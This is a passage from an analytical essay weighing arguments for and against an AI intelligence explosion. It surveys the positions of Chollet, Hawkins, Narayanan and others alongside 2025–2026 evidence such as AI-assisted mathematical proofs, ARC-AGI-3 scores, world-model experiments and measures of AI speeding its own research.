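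Chollet argued that improving the brain alone is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and leaving everything else as it was. In his view, civilisation designs AI, using its books, computers and institutions, and it has been improving itself for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. Hawkins also holds that a mind is largely what it has learned. Lanier would like Chollet's emphasis on the many people behind any one achievement.

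Yudkowsky replied that people are too alike to show what a different kind of mind could do. The smartest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate could. He also argued that a mind's need for some experience doesn't mean it needs so much that progress will be slow. In 2017, after three days of playing against itself, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed all the knowledge of Go that human players had built up over many generations.

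Go is as favourable an example as chess, but Yudkowsky's numbers for AI research are more modest. He guessed that if researchers thought a thousand times faster but had to use the same computers, progress might be only 50 times faster, so that a year's progress would take about a week. That would mean about 2 per cent of the present work is waiting for something that doesn't speed up. He and Chollet therefore agree that bottlenecks would eliminate most of the gain, but disagree about whether what remains is small.

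Yudkowsky was less convincing about science as a whole. Chollet claimed that scientific progress is roughly linear, and that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the 50 years before. Since the resources going into science grew enormously over that time, the returns to research must have been low. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this for recent history but blamed human bureaucracies, which he expected a unified machine to avoid. He gave little evidence for that. A better answer is that the self-improvement loop depends on the returns in one field, AI software, where progress has been rapid.

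Chollet's position on general intelligence has changed a great deal. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, which resembles Hawkins's definition, and published a set of puzzles called ARC to measure it. The talk described in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, from August 2024, had a narrower target than the 2017 essay. In it, he argued that language models could not become generally intelligent by scaling and that their apparent progress came from superficial fixes. He then left Google to start an AI company. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his hopes for systems that work out solutions to new problems as a programmer does. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

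Chollet once denied that general intelligence exists but is now trying to build it, and he rejects only one way of getting there. His puzzles have also become much less of an obstacle for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the third version, in which it must play unfamiliar games without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that it scored 99.9 per cent when the set-up preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Neither his project nor these scores commit Chollet to the idea of an intelligence explosion, since a system can learn new skills efficiently and still face every bottleneck he listed.

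### The complexity brake

A machine that improves itself has to know what to change. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that such knowledge becomes harder to gain as people learn more. They called this the complexity brake. Each discovery about the brain reveals finer structure, which needs its own specialists and theory. They thought software with human-level intelligence would require a detailed understanding of human cognition, and expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

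They shared Lanier's view that software lags far behind hardware and that AI programs are brittle, but they rejected Hawkins's starting point. They believed that evolution had shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, in which case there is no single circuit for engineers to find and copy.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, repeating his earlier argument about the small size of the genome. He now said that the cortex repeats one basic module about a billion times, a view closer to Hawkins's than the one he held in 2001. He also gave a better example of software progress than his speech programs. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers sped up the solution roughly 1,000-fold, and better algorithms sped it up another 43,000-fold.

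Developers built language models without understanding the brain, so the brake on neuroscience didn't slow them down. The same brake could still apply to AI research if each advance takes more work than the last. But the growth model still explodes at r = 2, where each advance already takes more work. The brake prevents an explosion only if it brings r down to 1 or below.

Research on computer chips had diminishing returns, but they were too weak to prevent explosive growth on their own. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping Moore's law on schedule took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. An 18-fold increase is only about four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the same years, so r in the growth model was about 5. Chip progress did not become explosive because people were doing the research, and better chips did not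 produce more chip designers.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion by considering human intelligence. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who sides with Kelly in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, quotes Chiang's observation that nobody with an IQ of 130 or 160 has ever raised someone else's from 70 to 100. If intelligence doesn't enable a person to do that, the argument goes, there is little reason to expect it to enable a machine to improve itself. One answer is that engineers routinely rewire neural networks connection by connection, test the result and undo changes that fail, which nobody can do with a brain.

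### When an exponential turns into an S-curve

Critics who doubt continued exponential growth more than machine intelligence usually argue, like the physicist Theodore Modis, that such growth levels off into an S-curve. Modis had compiled a list of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology, which Kurzweil used as evidence of accelerating change. Modis thought the milestones fitted an S-curve better and that the pace of change had peaked around the end of the twentieth century. He expected a limit for much the same reason as Hawkins.

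The usual S-curve has a simple formula. For something that starts at 1, at first doubles every year and has a ceiling of L, its size after t years is

L ÷ (1 + (L − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ)

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,857 | 999 |

After five years, the three columns differ by about 3 per cent, much less than the error in any measure of intelligence. Someone with only those five years of data couldn't tell whether the ceiling was a thousand, a million or nonexistent. The slowdown in the last column isn't obvious until year ten, when only one doubling remains. So AI progress probably follows an S-curve, but knowing this is almost no help in predicting when it will stop.

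The argument for a ceiling has to rest on something else, such as a physical limit or a shortage of data. Kelly asked what evidence shows that humans are not already at the maximum. Chess and Go provide plenty, because machines have surpassed the best human players. Alexander says nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling at any particular point, including just below the human level.

*Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) traces the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall to the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who made it in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. News reports revived the claim in late 2024. Lovely concludes only that nobody knows when progress will end, not that it will continue.

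In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) doubted that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. He also argued that Moore's law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it, so nobody should expect other technologies to improve at that pace without similar effort. Like Lanier, he thought the forecast distracted people from the technology they already had to deal with.

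Nordmann's best example was a device for sending messages from the brain to a computer. It sent 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006, and enthusiasts expected it to match speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that this projection left out the great concentration needed to send each bit. The enthusiasts' deadline passed unmet, but in 2023 two teams reported that paralysed people with implanted electrodes could produce 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation. These people only had to try to speak, so Nordmann's limit no longer applied. He was right about the original projection, but Kurzweil could fairly say that a new method had replaced an old one, as he always expects.

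None of this bears directly on Good's loop, which doesn't require technology to have accelerated before machines begin to do the research.

### Capability and its effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a machine could be extremely capable and still change the world slowly. They made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't deny that AI may transform society. They argue that inventing new methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt those products happen at different speeds, and that the whole process will take decades.

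When factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, for example, they gained little. The big improvements came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with Kelly that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and with Lanier that AI should not be treated as a separate species.

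Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but a weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, because AI companies are the first to use their own models. Those models could improve one another for years before most hospitals changed any of their procedures.

Narayanan took up this possibility in 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI now does. He lists six things that people often confuse: delegating a task to AI, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Achieving one does not imply the next. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, and he says they release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits to users. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode at that point.

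He gives two reasons why AI research may go the same way. First, individual scientists have been producing more while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures, and he thinks AI could make this worse by giving everyone similar ideas. Second, he expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify, leaving people with the work in between, such as deciding what is worth specifying. If AI proposes 1,000 experiments a week and people can properly judge 20, the other 980 either wait or go ahead without being properly judged.

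A company could choose the second option, and would be tempted to if a competitor were making progress. Narayanan seems to recognise this, since he calls the human bottleneck essential for keeping control and suggests that regulators concentrate on preventing a fully closed loop. His scepticism is therefore partly a recommendation, because he expects people to remain in the loop by default but also wants rules in case they don't.

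### Who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is the most striking convert. He had argued for decades that thought depends on analogy and on a mind's ability to represent itself, and he had regarded Kurzweil's forecasts with both scorn and unease. In 2022 he called GPT-3 "clueless about being clueless" after it gave serious answers to nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time.

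A year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines that rivalled people were probably centuries away, and now feared that they would soon far surpass people. His views changed partly because he had believed that a mind needs loops, in which activity feeds back on itself, while a language model passes signals through its layers in one direction for each word it produces. He would not have expected such a system to produce anything like deep thinking, and he concluded that he had been naive.

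One man's alarm is weak evidence about the future, and Hofstadter was still complaining in 2023 about how shallow GPT-4's prose was. His reason is more useful than his fear. He had a theory of which structure a mind requires, and systems without that structure did things he thought required it. Hawkins makes the same kind of claim about reference frames, and he faces the same kind of evidence. (A model does reread its own output as it writes, which is a loop of sorts, so Hofstadter may have given up more of his theory than he needed to.)

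The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that general intelligence was further off than his guests believed, mainly because models can't learn on the job, an ability that is also one of Hawkins's four requirements. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many people revised their predicted dates around the same time in response to new measurements of how much AI is speeding up its own development, though Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

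Pinker (2026), another of these critics, observes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the most likely year in "AI 2027" was then about six weeks away, although he acknowledges that its authors' median dates were later. His own forecasting record is no better. By Alexander's account, he guessed in 2022 that scaling would not fix language models' errors, such as failing to add one trophy to two, and GPT-4 could do the sum a year later.

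### What a sceptic can still hold

The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes what he thinks a responsible sceptic may believe. He breaks the forecast into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research and so speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. He sympathises with doubts about all three.

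Williams's responsible sceptic does not dismiss today's models as fancy autocomplete, deny that they can do things they already do, or confidently predict that progress will stall. The sceptic also does not assume that human abilities depend on some mysterious mechanism that machines could never reproduce. This standard excludes part of Lanier's case, since he wondered whether rational thought involves something nobody has described. It also excludes Hawkins's flat claim that an intelligence explosion will never happen, because Williams knows of no argument strong enough to support it.

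The doubts that survive concern speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than the forecasters expect, because it has to wait for experiments, as Hawkins argues, and runs into bottlenecks, as Chollet argues. Superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful than they expect, as Kelly's view that intelligence has many dimensions suggests. The transformation may also be more gradual, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Williams stresses that the best arguments of this kind do not dispute the direction of change.

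He also defends a general presumption against extraordinary claims, because crazy things rarely happen. The stronger the presumption, the more evidence a claim needs. If someone gives a forecast one chance in 100, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, the chance rises to about one in six. The presumption has done badly on AI so far. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Good forecasters will be wrong about once in every 43 predictions made at those odds, so one miss proves little, but it suggests that their starting point was too low.

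Williams concludes that sceptics have to allow for being wrong, and that societies should give this possibility heavy weight in their decisions. Kelly conceded in 2017 that he could be wrong, but he compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which he said deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern other policy. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a chance of about one in 5,000 per century. Few people who accept the evidence Williams lists could put the chance of an intelligence explosion anywhere near that low.

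## Evidence on whether larger models become generally intelligent

Hawkins argues that intelligence requires a model of the world learned through the senses and movement. If he is right, language models, which are trained mainly on text, should learn slowly and fail on problems unlike any they have seen. Lanier argues that AI is only people's work put together in new ways, which would mean that these systems blend what people have already done and add little. These predictions are inferences from their arguments, since neither critic proposed a test.

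By December 2026 both expectations had failed badly in mathematics. Hawkins's had held up better for robots and for learning on the job.

### Problems nobody had solved

In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take specialists days or weeks to solve. The best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see many of its problems, but Epoch held others back, and with a score that high the model can't have failed many of those.

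People wrote the questions but gave no help during the test. The writers already knew the answers, though, so a model could in principle get full marks by thoroughly learning what mathematicians can already do. Open problems are a better test of Lanier's expectation.

The most famous of them was the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error, here 130, never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling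 all 175,187 files and running two independently written checkers, which found no errors.

Alpöge contributed substantially. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge traces the argument to one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had found a simple proof of a related statement about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. He built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most 100 solutions. The repeats make this limit sharp, but they depend on differentiation, and nobody knew how to differentiate whole numbers.

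Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude to the real situation that most resembled that setting. Claude then proposed imitating the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The chain would have about √X links to handle primes up to X. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took six weeks and started from a result that OpenAI had published on 6 October.

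Lanier could fairly call this a collaboration. It involved a mathematician who had been preparing for the problem since his student days, a rival company's theorem and a large body of published work. It is much harder to say that the model added little. Mathematicians had most of the same published work and had not found the proof, and a week earlier forecasters still expected one in about 2035. (Alessandro Maria Masullo has a rival draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI, but by his own account it is far from ready.)

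In March, Terence Tao said that a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, itself written with AI help, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

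The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is stronger evidence against Lanier on this point. Human researchers had got roughly halfway to proving it in 2018, and OpenAI's model proved the whole conjecture in October. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Alpöge had supplied a key idea to the model he worked with, but no human partner did so here. People had still posed the problem, developed the theory around it and built the model.

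The division of labour behind the September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow is in dispute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on a rival proof with Alpöge, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result in November.

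These proofs also count against Hawkins's theory. In *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that a mathematician moves between equations much as a finger moves over a cup, and learns how by doing it. Yet models that had never touched anything solved problems that every mathematician who tried them had failed to solve. Either a network can develop something that functions like reference frames without being built to Hawkins's design, or mathematics doesn't need reference frames.

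However, mathematics may be an unusually favourable subject, since it allows automatic checking and needs no experiments. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work on anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI. Kai Williams suggests that models might instead solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Scaling, practice and numbers

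Scaling up the training on text doesn't explain these results by itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a network already trained on text and, without enlarging it, used reinforcement learning to train it further on problems with checkable answers. The network's score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question. Both gains still depended on a network that a great deal of scaling had produced.

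Practice may have added less than it seems. Yang Yue and colleagues found later that year that, given a few hundred attempts at each problem, networks without the practice solved at least as many problems as networks with it. A network that produces a correct solution once in 200 attempts, on average, has a 72 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 256. Reinforcement learning can make the network produce that solution nearly every time, which is very useful but isn't a new ability. A group at Nvidia then trained a network for much longer, and it solved problems that the original network never solved, even with many attempts. Finding a new proof of a famous conjecture is presumably a problem of that kind, since an early model wouldn't have found one in any realistic number of attempts.

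Using many copies of a model also helps. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026), the Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent running continuously.

The 2026 proofs each used a stronger base model, more practice and more computation at once, so nobody can separate the effects of these changes as clearly as in DeepSeek's experiment. All of this is compatible with Chollet's narrower claim that training on text alone would not produce general intelligence. But companies now put so much computing power into practice that it has become a kind of scaling too, and it still uses neural networks without any of the machinery that Hawkins thinks essential.

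### Games without instructions

Chollet's group designed the games in ARC-AGI-3, its third set of puzzles, to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares, and the player must discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, memory and the ability to discover a goal among the abilities the designers meant to test. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the games when they came out in March 2026, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

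The scoring is severe. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and the AI takes a, its score for the level is

(h ÷ a)²

up to a maximum of 1. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an AI taking twice as many actions as a person keeps only 25 per cent of the credit. One taking five times as many would keep 4 per cent. A very low score can therefore come from a system that solves some levels clumsily as well as from one that solves none.

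The scores below come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ARC Prize, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
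| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A set-up, or harness, is the software that shows the model each screen and passes back its moves. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The alternative uses two settings, one that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and one that condenses it when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with both settings on.

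*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only partly right. Between July and September, the best score in ARC Prize's own set-ups rose by 55 points, more than the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores. The harness also contains no information about the games. People who play them can remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with a person. The lower score measures how well a model can work from its own notes.

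Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It did so by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and using them to plan. These rules are a world model by any ordinary definition, and Astra learned them by acting and watching the results, as Hawkins says an intelligent machine must. Zeng and colleagues had got older models to do much the same by telling them to write each game's rules as a program and test it against everything seen so far. Their models scored 95 to 99 per cent on the public games, although the method reran low-scoring games with a second model or setting and kept the better result.

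ARC Prize's bills are also evidence on whether thought can replace experience. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort, for $48,090, and 62.7 per cent at the highest effort, for $26,098. At the highest effort it reasoned more about each move but needed fewer moves, so the total cost fell. Hawkins had argued that a fast mind must still wait for its experiments, but in this test more reasoning reduced the number of experiments Astra needed.

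Large models were not essential. ARC Prize's contest on Kaggle limits programs to nine hours on one graphics chip with no internet connection, and the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent on hidden games. On the previous generation of puzzles, which were static, a network with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69 per cent.

The games have few, fixed rules, though, and nothing happens between turns. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called Astra "Proto-AGI" because it learned quickly and built world models but had not shown human-level ability across ordinary life or open-ended invention. ARC Prize plans to test invention in ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027.

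### Maps inside the network

A model that writes down rules has a world model that anyone can read. Researchers have run separate experiments on whether networks also form one internally, without writing it down.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The model was given no board or rules, yet its next move was legal more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Li's group then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The probe got about 98 per cent of squares right, compared with 74 per cent when the model was untrained. When the researchers altered the activity to encode a disc of the other colour, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using this internal map to choose its moves.

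Researchers who analyzed the model's internals in 2024 found that it computed the state of the board using many narrow rules, each covering a few squares in one particular arrangement. The model did represent the board internally, but without using the simple general rule that a person learns in a minute.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 how such a patchwork can fail. They trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, and it gave valid directions nearly every time. But the street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, forcing detours, the model's accuracy fell to 67 per cent.

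Their 2025 experiment used planets. Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems, and it predicted where each planet would be next with great accuracy. Newton explained such orbits with one law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had found that law, it should have needed only a little extra training to report the forces. It reported them badly. The formula that best fitted its answers was nonsense, and a different nonsense for each sample of solar systems. Three leading language models of the time, given some of the forces and asked for the rest, also produced wrong laws, although they had certainly read Newton's.

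The result supports Hawkins's suspicion that good prediction can rest on associations, but it doesn't show that networks can only learn this way. A network can predict an orbit without representing the force, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues made three changes to the training. They had the network predict positions as continuous numbers, added noise to the positions it saw, and let it look back only a few steps. With just the first two changes, the network learned ellipses. The third left it too little history to fit a curve, and it came to represent forces, although none of the changes gave it information about gravity.

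Networks do form internal maps, but a map that is good enough for the training task may be wrong beyond it. High scores on familiar cases can't distinguish such a map from one that also holds in new cases. The ARC games are better evidence because every game is new.

### Learning after training

Hawkins argues that an intelligent machine must learn continuously, and current systems meet this requirement less well than his others. Nothing Astra works out in one game carries over to the next unless someone saves its notes. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has also never played.

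The obvious remedy, continuing to adjust the parameters, brings back catastrophic forgetting. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and tested it on older general knowledge. Adjusting all the parameters cut its score on the old questions by 89 per cent, and a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters cut it by 71 per cent. Lin's group then used a network with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly. This cut the score by only 11 per cent. Monty avoids forgetting in a similar way.

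Facts learned through the parameters can also be inflexible. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer when asked who or what B is, though it could when the sentence was in its prompt. This is a reason to keep facts in notes, which a model can read and reason about freely. But notes take up space, and someone or something has to decide what goes in them. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point drop when it had only its own notes suggests that models choose imperfectly.

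A company's models do keep learning in a looser sense, though the learning happens in batches and across the series more than within any one model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and each new version can train on what people and earlier versions have done since the previous release.

### Compared with a child

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), or roughly 27 trillion words. That is about 270,000 times as many.

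The gap is smaller for grammar. In the first year of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on no more than 100 million words, the best entries outdid some models trained on trillions of words, mostly on tests of grammar. Most of the extra text evidently helps models learn other things, such as facts, programming and mathematics, about which no child knows as much as a large model does.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that comparisons of how much data children and language models learn from should include sight. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times the text used to train a large model a few years ago. But children blind from birth also learn to talk, so sight can't fully explain how few words children need to learn language.

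In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one toddler wore now and then between the ages of six months and two years. The network matched a word to the correct one of four pictures 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A two-year-old would do much better, but the recordings covered only about 1 per cent of the child's waking life, and the network had no built-in coordinates and could not move.

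Hawkins is therefore right that such systems learn slowly during training, but he is wrong about how trained models handle new games, since Astra needed fewer actions than most people. The long training seems to give a model the ability to learn quickly afterwards, at least when the new task is short enough to fit in its context.

The supply of text limits scaling. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion usable tokens of public human writing, roughly eight times the amount used to train Qwen3. A common rule is that training text should grow with the square root of computing power, so eight times as much text would support about 70 times as much computing power, slightly less than two tenfold increases. After that, progress has to come from practice, text that models write themselves, or better learning methods.

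### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Housework is the nearest practical test of Hawkins's theory, because every kitchen differs and a robot has to act on what it sees. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested robots running its model π0.5 in homes they had never entered, on tasks such as putting dishes in the sink or tidying a bedroom. The model improved steadily as its training covered more homes. After training in about 100 homes, it did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had also trained in that home.

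The system's failures showed that it did not reliably understand the situation. It could not manage some drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. A contest later that year set 50 longer household tasks in a detailed simulation and provided 10,000 demonstrations to learn from. The winning entry earned 26 per cent of the available credit. By then, models were already winning gold medals in mathematics competitions.

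Hawkins would predict this pattern, but π0.5 also contradicts his group. Leadholm and colleagues had argued that language models learn in the wrong order, with words before things, but that order at least worked for π0.5. Physical Intelligence started with a model trained on text and pictures from the web, then taught it to move. Less than 3 per cent of the examples in its first stage of robot training came from mobile robots doing housework. When the company left out the web material, the robot did worse with kinds of objects it had not seen before.

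### Which gaps matter to an explosion

Hawkins could accept every one of these scores and still deny that the systems are intelligent, because he judges a system by how it learns and stores knowledge. That definition is reasonable for understanding brains, but a forecast of an intelligence explosion depends only on what a system can do. The growth model does not depend on whether AI software contains reference frames, and Good's loop runs if a system without them can improve its successor.

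The shortcomings therefore matter to the forecast only where AI research requires fixing them. Poor robotics matters least, because researchers develop AI software on computers and people can keep installing the chips. Clumsy robots would still slow any expansion that needed new factories and power stations.

Models need enormous amounts of text to learn, and AI companies already supply it. This need for data would hinder a model learning to do research if it could learn only by studying thousands of great discoveries, because there aren't that many. But a model can practise on small experiments that produce a score within minutes, where it doesn't need to learn from as few examples as a child does.

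Memory is a more serious problem. A research project can last for months, and its conclusions depend as much on why earlier experiments failed as on what they found. No current system can keep track of all this, so the ARC scores that models get when relying on their own notes may predict performance on long projects better than the near-perfect scores do. Retraining every few months improves the next model without helping one that is halfway through a project.

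The weakness that Vafa's group found in the orbit model could also affect a machine doing AI research. AI developers often test an idea on small networks and extrapolate to large ones that cost far more to train. A machine that had learned only how small runs usually look would predict those well but get the large run wrong, as the taxi model did when streets closed. The large run would expose the error, but each mistake could waste weeks and a great deal of money.

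The hardest gap to measure is in choosing what to try. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, and Claude could use Lean to check whether a proof was complete. Even so, Alpöge chose the simplified setting that led to the proof. Mathematicians had spent decades deciding which problems were worth solving before any model attempted them, and AI researchers have a much vaguer list of problems.

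## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development

Claude does a growing share of the work of developing new versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, and includes a first set of numbers. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the measured work and did none of it fully autonomously.

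Those numbers show who does the work. They don't show whether the work now goes faster, or whether Good's loop has begun to close.

### What a feedback loop would look like

A company that spends more every year can buy more chips, hire more people and release better models without any help from AI. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development should therefore show that progress is speeding up by more than the extra chips and staff can explain, and that AI's work is the cause. In an intelligence explosion, the speed-up should also keep growing as the models improve. A burst of progress is weak evidence by itself, because a new method that people thought of can also produce one.

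Revenue creates another feedback loop, because better models bring in money that buys chips for the next ones. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate increased.

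Suppose one company starts with revenue of $90 million and triples it every year, while another starts with $10 million and multiplies it by ten. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A chart that follows whichever company has the best AI model can likewise show progress speeding up when no single company has sped up.

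### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. The best model in March 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about an hour. At an 80 per cent success rate, its horizon was only about 15 minutes.

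The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace held, models would reach about 520 hours, or three months of skilled work, in roughly another 15 months.

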